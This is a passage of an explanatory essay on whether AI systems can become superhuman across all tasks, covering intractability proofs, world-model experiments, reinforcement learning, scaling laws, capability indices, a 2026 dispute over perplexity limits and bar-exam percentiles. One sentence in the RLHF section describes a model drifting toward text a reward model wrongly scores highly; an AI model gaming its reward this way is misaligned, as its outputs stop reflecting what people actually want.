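Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much more sweeping claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say they have proved that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows so fast with problem size that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. If they were right, systems that learn from data could not reach human-level performance, let alone exceed it.

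The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw examples of situations, each paired with what a person did in it. The task is to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that behaves acceptably in new situations. The program only has to do so noticeably more often than random choice would.

The proof then uses a puzzle that computer scientists already knew to be intractable. Someone supplies strings of bits, labels each string 0 or 1, and promises that either a short program predicts every label or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing. The puzzle is to work out which. If the engineer had a reliable and efficient method for finding good programs, they could solve the puzzle by running the method on the strings and checking whether the resulting program beats guessing. Since no efficient method can solve the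 puzzle, the engineer's method can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw lies in how the proof treats the data. The labels in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of scrambling functions used in cryptography. The proof rules out a method that can learn all such patterns. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Records of human chess games, for instance, obey the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail at the puzzle.

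Guerzhoy adds that one could replace "human-like intelligence" in the proof with "recognizing the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, without changing the mathematics. Yet neural networks learned to recognize those photographs more than a decade ago. The proof would even show that no network can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so their behaviour does include unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy replies that human working memory is too small for this. People use pen and paper or write code, and if the training data includes those intermediate steps, the learning problem may become much easier. A repaired proof would also have to account for networks learning some patterns more easily than others. For example, the design of image-recognition networks suits natural images.

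Guerzhoy hasn't proved the opposite, and someone may still find a valid theorem. But this one sets such a low standard that chatbots meet it across an enormous range of situations. Although no single system can refute a claim about how difficulty grows with size, their success makes it hard to believe that human behaviour is anywhere near the worst case.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

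LeCun also has a broader objection that doesn't depend on compounding errors. He thinks children learn about gravity and inertia mostly by watching the world, and that text leaves out most of this knowledge. In April 2026, according to Brown University (2026), he was still arguing that AI needs a "world model", which predicts the state of the world after a given action. He argued that building one will take a new approach that uses video, audio and other noisy data.

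Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts well also learns a world model. They used planetary orbits, which Kepler described accurately before Newton explained them. They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of 1,000 planetary positions. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation.

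Anyone who understands why the planets move as they do can also work out the force on them. Newton's law says that

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict this force, giving it the true value at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

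They then fine-tuned it on thousands more solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. The program found a different law for each of five samples, and all five were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law all five times.

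A light planet's mass hardly affects its path around a heavy star, so the network couldn't learn the mass from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces from every test system, which left distance as the only quantity that varied. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The network still didn't find the law in either case.

In an experiment with the board game Othello, researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board that a list of moves would produce. It often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the legal next moves on its board frequently matched those on the correct one. This suggests that such networks learn to track roughly as much of the board as they need to predict a legal move, which is all their training rewards.

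Pretraining did help with at least one other task. A Transformer trained to predict Othello moves could later learn to say which colour had more pieces on the board with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. Vafa and colleagues also note that an earlier project recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. The data therefore contained the information needed to find the law, although training on prediction alone didn't recover it.

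Large language models have an advantage over the small network because their training data includes physics textbooks. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were also poor. The models can state Newton's law, so the failure was in recognizing that it applied. The test was small, with five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old. Still, it shows that knowing a principle and using it unprompted are separate skills, and a system needs both to beat specialists at every task.

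### The argument from experience

Other critics of imitation are optimistic about superhuman AI. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman across many important ones.

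They assume that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. How much this slows progress has to be judged from trends. They add that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside existing human knowledge, so no human data can contain them. That claim is too strong as stated, because a new theorem can follow from facts that people have already written down.

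Their point about inherited mistakes is harder to answer. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem as the work of spirits, and voting among the people of the time would not have corrected it. People got past such ideas by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton conclude that AI systems must do the same and learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

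Most real-world tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. Silver and Sutton reply that the world is full of measurable results, such as costs, exam marks, crop yields and heart rates, and that a system could learn from a user's feedback which of them matter to that user. But an agent can attempt a million proofs in the time it takes to find out whether one patient's treatment has worked, and it can't safely try a million treatments. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems succeeded in games but never progressed from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world.

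Models would also have to retain what they learn from experience. A new employee can learn from a mistake and avoid it the next day, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, and little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. Developers can have an agent keep notes and read them later, which works for facts ("this client wants invoices in euros") but is a poor substitute for skill gained through practice.

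Silver and Sutton want agents that learn continuously over months or years. Physics World reported that Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI knowledge humans already have leaves open the question of how it "can learn for itself to solve problems". He has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Learning from experience* (2026) puts the company's first funding round at a reported $1 billion or so. The funding suggests that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works outside games and mathematics.

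### How human preferences shape a model

Most chatbots have already been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method can do something that imitation can't, but it has its own limit.

Researchers call the network that learns to predict people's preferences a reward model. Its scores for two answers to the same question, r(A) and r(B), imply a probability that a person will prefer A:

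P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer that the person really chose, much as in pretraining. Take the traveller with five minutes to spare. If the reward model scores the "yes" with a warning at 2 and the lecture on rail travel at 0, it predicts that people will choose the warning 88% of the time. The loss is 0.13 if they do and 2.13 if they don't. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this loss over many thousands of comparisons.

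Training the language model on these scores includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The quantity to maximize is the average, over the model's own answers, of

r(answer) − β × ln(new probability of the answer / original probability of the answer).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model would drift towards strange text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. If training fully optimizes the penalized reward, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β).

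| Answer | Score | Original probability | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare "yes" | 1 | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| "Yes", with a warning | 2 | 30% | 56% | 78% |
| A lecture on rail travel | 0 | 10% | 3% | under 1% |

The training has made the second most common answer the most common one, which lowering the temperature cannot do. Even if most web pages give Sydney as the capital of Australia, raters who look up the answer can push the model towards Canberra.

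Raters can steer a model toward better answers only if they recognize them. Silver and Sutton say that relying on raters' judgement usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling", since the model cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They contrast an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with a person who eats the cake. The ceiling is higher than it sounds, because people can often judge work they couldn't have produced, as many readers do with novels. But if only one surgeon knows the right way to operate, raters can still reject that surgeon's technique because it looks wrong to them.

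Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of the human raters. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and it outperformed its teacher. On standard language tasks, with an adjustment that reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 recovered much of the gap between the teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. It recovered far less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The experiment shows that a student model doesn't have to reproduce all of a poor supervisor's errors. The method works by drawing out abilities the student already has, so it is less promising for skills that neither model has.

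### When a program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not need human raters. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human Go players and then improved by playing against itself, with wins and losses as the reward. A move that every expert considers a mistake is still rewarded if it wins games. Its successor, AlphaZero, started from random play and used no human games. Silver and Sutton note that it found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. In these games, at least, performance is not capped at the level of human knowledge.

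Language models differ from AlphaZero in that they start from human text, and researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to it. Yue and colleagues raised the question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after such training using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

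pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the original model solves each in 10% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45%, compared with 10% for the original. Given 100 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

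Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. Given enough tries, the original models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. On this evidence, the training made good answers more frequent, but it added no new ones and even lost some. By contrast, fine-tuning on the written-out reasoning of a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

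Given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem, the original model may sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which would make its score overstate its ability. This is less of a problem in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a set of tests.

The training may also have been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept the penalty for drifting from the original model, but periodically replaced the original with a more recent copy of the model being trained, so that it could move further over time. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The improvement was smallest where the starting model was already strong, which may explain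 part of the disagreement.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two of them in a row. The model went on to solve problems that required longer chains of operations than any in its training. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions didn't have this effect. The reinforcement learning result is encouraging for the claim about superhuman breadth, because the models in the fictional-world experiment had struggled to combine facts from different sources.

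The distinction between adding an ability and bringing one out is also less sharp than it looks. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will write the whole proof about once in 10 billion attempts, so technically it already has the ability. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time, which in practice amounts to a new ability. By the same technical standard, AlphaZero learned nothing new either, since a player who moves at random has some tiny chance of playing any brilliant game. The practical question is whether training can reach good answers that were too rare to find by sampling. To do that, it needs at least an occasional success, or partial success, to reward.

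### Do the gains spread?

Only some human tasks have results that can be checked. For reinforcement learning to help models reach superhuman performance on all tasks, either developers must find ways to check the rest, or the gains from mathematics and programming must carry over to them.

Huan and colleagues looked for such transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They tested more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other areas. The training method made a large difference. When they trained the same model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning tended to preserve or improve its performance elsewhere, whereas fine-tuning on written solutions often damaged it. Yuan and colleagues likewise found that skill at combining operations carried over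 to a different kind of puzzle, provided the model already knew that puzzle's basic operations.

That condition is demanding. A habit such as working step by step or checking a result may help with almost any task, including a legal brief or a family budget. But practising algebra won't give a model knowledge it never acquired. The tests of transfer also mostly use questions with right answers, since researchers need some way to mark them. Developers still have to rely on a person's judgement, or a model of it, for questions like the traveller's about whether five minutes is *enough*, and the raters' ceiling remains on such tasks.

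## Trend lines: what scaling laws and capability indices predict

Arguments about imitation and feedback can show what a kind of training might achieve, but not when, or how large a model it would take. To estimate those, people who expect superhuman systems point to a long run of measurements. Models kept improving as they got bigger and had more data and better training, sometimes by almost exactly the amount forecast.

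### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in a given input cuts loss by a fixed percentage. Ten times as many parameters cut it by about 16%, as long as the model had enough data. Some of the trends held over more than seven powers of ten. These results gave developers grounds to pay for a huge model before anyone had built one, and OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months later.

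The 2020 paper advised spending most of any extra computing power on a larger network. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little data.

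For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.937. With ten times as many of each, it predicts 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.814. Training compute grows with parameters times tokens, so the second model needs about a hundred times as much compute to lower the loss by 0.12.

DeepMind trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, with about as much computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens. The scaling law predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, 0.05 higher than for Chinchilla. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 60% for Gopher, so small changes in loss can matter a good deal.

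In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from a figure in the Hoffmann paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. They estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

| Model | Loss, Hoffmann constants | Loss, Besiroglu constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
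| Ten times both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and data | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The original fit and the re-estimate predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, which is close to the measured range. For the larger model, which is further from that range, the original fit predicts a loss just below the lowest that the re-estimate allows at any scale. The curve therefore predicts the next model's loss well but poorly estimates where improvement ends.

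### Which abilities come with a lower loss?

Loss is an average over all tokens, and very few tokens test any one skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss drops by only 0.00045. The fall of 0.12 in the example above could consist of more than 250 improvements of that size or of slightly better guesses about everything, and the formula can't distinguish the two.

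The sceptical GPT-3-era essay *larger language models may disappoint you* considers a worst case in which most of the abilities people mean by "AGI" appear only when loss is very close to its irreducible minimum, which would take an absurd amount of scaling to reach. The models that followed GPT-3 make it hard to believe that this is true of most such abilities, but it could still be true of some, and a model would need those too to be superhuman at *all* tasks.

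According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted the model's score on a set of programming problems. But on a test called "hindsight neglect", which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

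In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On several tasks, including simple arithmetic, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

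Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps in performance came mostly from how answers were scored. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, that probability rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump when only fully correct answers count. When the researchers gave partial credit, the curves became smooth.

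This explains many of the jumps but doesn't help much with forecasting, since someone who needs the sum can't use an answer with only four correct digits. It also doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tests models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring. The more useful dispute now is about how far ahead anyone can predict capabilities. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning models still too weak for a task could sometimes predict success for models with up to four times the computing power, which is some way short of predicting a whole generation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when OpenAI published a chart of its models' losses in November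 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on it.

### The supply of human text

Scaling by this formula also requires more and more data. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. Their revised *Will we run out of data?* (2024) was less pessimistic, partly because filtered web pages had worked well as training data. It estimated the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens and projected that developers would be training on about that much sometime between 2026 and 2032.

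With Hoffmann's constants, training on 300 trillion tokens reduces the data penalty to 0.04, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. A large enough model would therefore achieve most of the possible improvement in average prediction by the time the text runs out. But better average prediction is weak evidence of ability in skills that people rarely write about.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that there is only one internet and that pretraining as the field knew it would end. But developers have found ways to get more from the same internet. Muennighoff and colleagues showed in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text. Better selection helps even more, at least in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined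 public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used about 1/60,000 of the computing power used to train Chinchilla, and the tests were fairly easy, so the ratio may not hold for leading models.

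Developers can also train models on text written by models, known as synthetic data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) warned that when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, the models lose the rare parts of the original data first. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) replied that this collapse doesn't happen if developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it.

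Synthetic data can make a model more capable than the data's source only if there is a way to separate good outputs from bad ones. In mathematics a proof checker can do this, as it did for AlphaProof. Nobody has such a filter for advice to a grieving family, so training a model on its own examples of that advice may add nothing new.

### An index of many tests

Loss is one way to chart progress, and test scores are the other. Single tests wear out, though. Once leading models get nearly full marks, a test can't tell them apart, and the tests that replace it are too hard for the older models. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests on one scale. It grew out of a paper with Google DeepMind researchers that treats each test as having a difficulty b and each model as having an ability θ:

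expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model one unit above should score 73%, and a model two units above 88%. Overlapping tests connect models that never took the same one, much as chess ratings can compare players who never met.

Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gopher has 104, Chinchilla 111 and the first GPT-4 126. Gemini 3 Pro led at the end of 2025 with 154. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to that month's *The Epoch Brief*.

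The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this speed-up by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted later results. It found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit was usually a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a less steep one for other models.

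The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have done little reinforcement learning under these conditions. Epoch AI acknowledges that the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated as much.

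nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, adds a wrinkle. The 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models had their own in late 2025, of about the same size. If each developer got one doubling of its pace from large-scale reinforcement learning, the record shows a single improvement in method that arrived at different times. On that reading, one should extend the present slope and not expect it to keep steepening.

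### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, a disagreement between two leading developers brought the two measures into conflict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He therefore proposed perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) as a shared measure for developers. They would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

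Pachocki also released the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model, and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

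The sudden drop may partly reflect OpenAI catching up. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and may then have applied two years of research and new computing power all at once. If so, the steep line is a bad basis for a forecast. Either way, the drop counts against the view that pretraining could yield no further gains.

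Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, answered in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. First, it misses what reinforcement learning adds. Second, developers can shift it through their choice of training data or test format (summarized in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Third, a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

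OpenAI's own figures provide the evidence for the first drawback. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) lists them next to scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points despite having nearly the same loss. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

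*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. For example, suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a 51% probability every time, so its top choice is always right, and its average loss (the logarithm of perplexity) is 0.67. The second gives the right answer a 99% probability on nine questions and 1% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong but has a lower average loss of 0.47.

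Pretraining still matters. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the perplexity of the base models behind 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in the reasoning models' Epoch scores. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best public models. Roughly the other half was associated with better prediction, as measured by lower perplexity. Ivanov acknowledges that the result may not carry over to closed models.

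For a time, the split was more lopsided at OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, but scored 26 points higher on Epoch AI's index. That gain is evidence that adding reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to pretraining improves capabilities. It gives little support to the strict claim that scaling up pretraining on internet data is enough by itself.

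### Putting people on the scale

A score of 150 or 174 ranks a model against other models but doesn't show how it compares with a person. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, tried to make that comparison by entering groups of people into the index's framework as if they were models. It took human scores from published studies and sorted them into tiers. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, people with doctoral training in the subject scored 70% to 81%, and equally qualified people from other fields scored 22%.

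| Group | Estimated ability | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Close, but not yet reached |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

These abilities are in the framework's original units, in which GPT-5 scores 2.81. The forecast extends a straight line through the best models and has a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval looks too narrow, because Epoch AI's page on the index gives an average pace of about 0.6 units a year. At that pace, closing GPT-5's gap of 1.72 units would take almost three years, which would put the crossing in mid-2028, after the interval ends.

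The human data are even more limited, with two to four scores for most groups. The top tier appears to rest on two scores, one from a leading player of a game about guessing where a photograph was taken and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who got 90% on a set of competition problems. Models had passed 90% on those problems by 2025, so the high bar for top performers probably depends a lot on the geography game.

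The group also left out 8 of the 38 tests, mainly common-sense tests that are easy for people and have been hard for models. With those tests included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The group blames missing data, which is reasonable because ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests and experts the scientific ones. But models also did unusually badly on the omitted tests compared with people. Leaving them out is defensible in a study of technical skill, but it removes much of the evidence against superhuman breadth.

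A commenter objected that the project's claims clearly can't be true in any ordinary sense, since average humans, generalists and domain experts are all still employable. The group replied that real experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the models. Both points hold, because the tests consist of short, well-defined questions and most of a job does not. Continued employment isn't conclusive evidence against the claims, though, since law, habit and cost can keep people in work that a machine could do. Trials on the work itself are better evidence than either test scores or employment.

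### What a straight line assumes

The formula behind the index gives each model a single number for ability, and it assumes that a model with a higher number than an expert will do better on *every* test, whatever its difficulty. Once the trend line for the best models crosses the line for the best people, the formula therefore predicts that models will be better at everything. The assumption is often roughly right for humans, since someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can nearly always answer a simple question about the order of events. Models routinely violate it, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab is working on a version that includes several kinds of ability.

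*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small increase in score might make a model much more useful or make no difference. The index's formula sets the distances between models, but those distances depend on which tests Epoch AI includes. A steady gain of 16 points a year therefore doesn't necessarily mean steady progress at a job such as running a school.

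Benchmarks mostly test skills that are easy to grade, so a rising capability index is most informative about work that resembles its tests. Even if the index kept rising at the same rate for ten more years, we could not infer from it whether a model can calm a frightened patient, unless that skill happens to improve along with skill at mathematics.

The trend line will continue only if its causes do, and computing power may not be the main one. Faisal reports that Anthropic has disclosed training most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That is far fewer than outsiders had assumed, so better methods must have contributed more to the progress. No scaling law predicts how fast people, or AI systems, will find better methods. Developers may also slow down on purpose. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks because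 of concern about AI systems improving themselves. If limits like those Pachocki proposes take hold, the line could flatten while the method still had room to improve.

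## Exams and benchmarks: what high scores show

Capability indices combine dozens of tests, but the claims that reach the public are usually about a single test. In the best-known example, OpenAI announced at GPT-4's launch in March 2023 that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers.

### The bar exam and the 90th percentile

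GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, where the most common pass mark is 270. The 200 multiple-choice questions and the written section, which has six essays and two practical tasks, are worth 200 points each. GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice questions and 140 on the written section. The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so any percentile given for GPT-4's score is an estimate.

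*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found no source in OpenAI's own documents for the estimate that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile. The researchers who ran the simulation had mentioned an online percentile chart in a footnote to a draft paper, and a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois does put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and their scores tend to be lower. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

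Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups. First-time test takers average 287.6 points. If their scores follow a bell curve, about 31% fail by scoring below 270, and another 31% pass but score below GPT-4's 298. GPT-4 thus outscores about 62% of all first-time takers and about 45% of those who pass (31/69).

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
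| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The paper's abstract gives 48th for the whole exam in the last row, but its tables and the arithmetic give 45th.)

GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and only the comparison group changes. The 90th percentile figure is roughly right when GPT-4 is compared with people who sat the exam in February. The last row is the most relevant to whether a model can outdo lawyers. Among those who passed, GPT-4 ranks slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on writing, which is closer to lawyers' daily work. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion.

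The written score is questionable. The graders were lawyers, but they had no official rubric or training in marking this exam, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. They compared the essays with sample answers from Maryland whose marks are unknown. The multiple-choice score is more reliable. When Martínez reran that half, GPT-4 got 75.6% of questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original test. But the score varied considerably with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples, which raised it from the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers to the 87th.

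Models have since surpassed such scores. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested leading models on mock versions of the three-level exam for investment analysts, and six passed every level. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.6% on the first level and 92.0% on the written answers of the third. Those models are now a year old, and it is no longer notable for a model to pass a professional exam.

### Why an exam can suit people and mislead about a model

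Psychologists use "construct validity" to mean how well a test score supports the claim based on it. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity and found at least one weakness in nearly every paper. An exam that works well for people can fail for a model in several ways.

The most familiar problem with high scores is contamination. If a test's questions are in the training data, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) classed 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as contaminated, and two-thirds in the worst subject. A model that had memorized all the leaked answers and got 80% of the other questions right would score about 83%, only three points too high. Leaks on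 that scale raise a model's score, but they can't explain scores above 90%.

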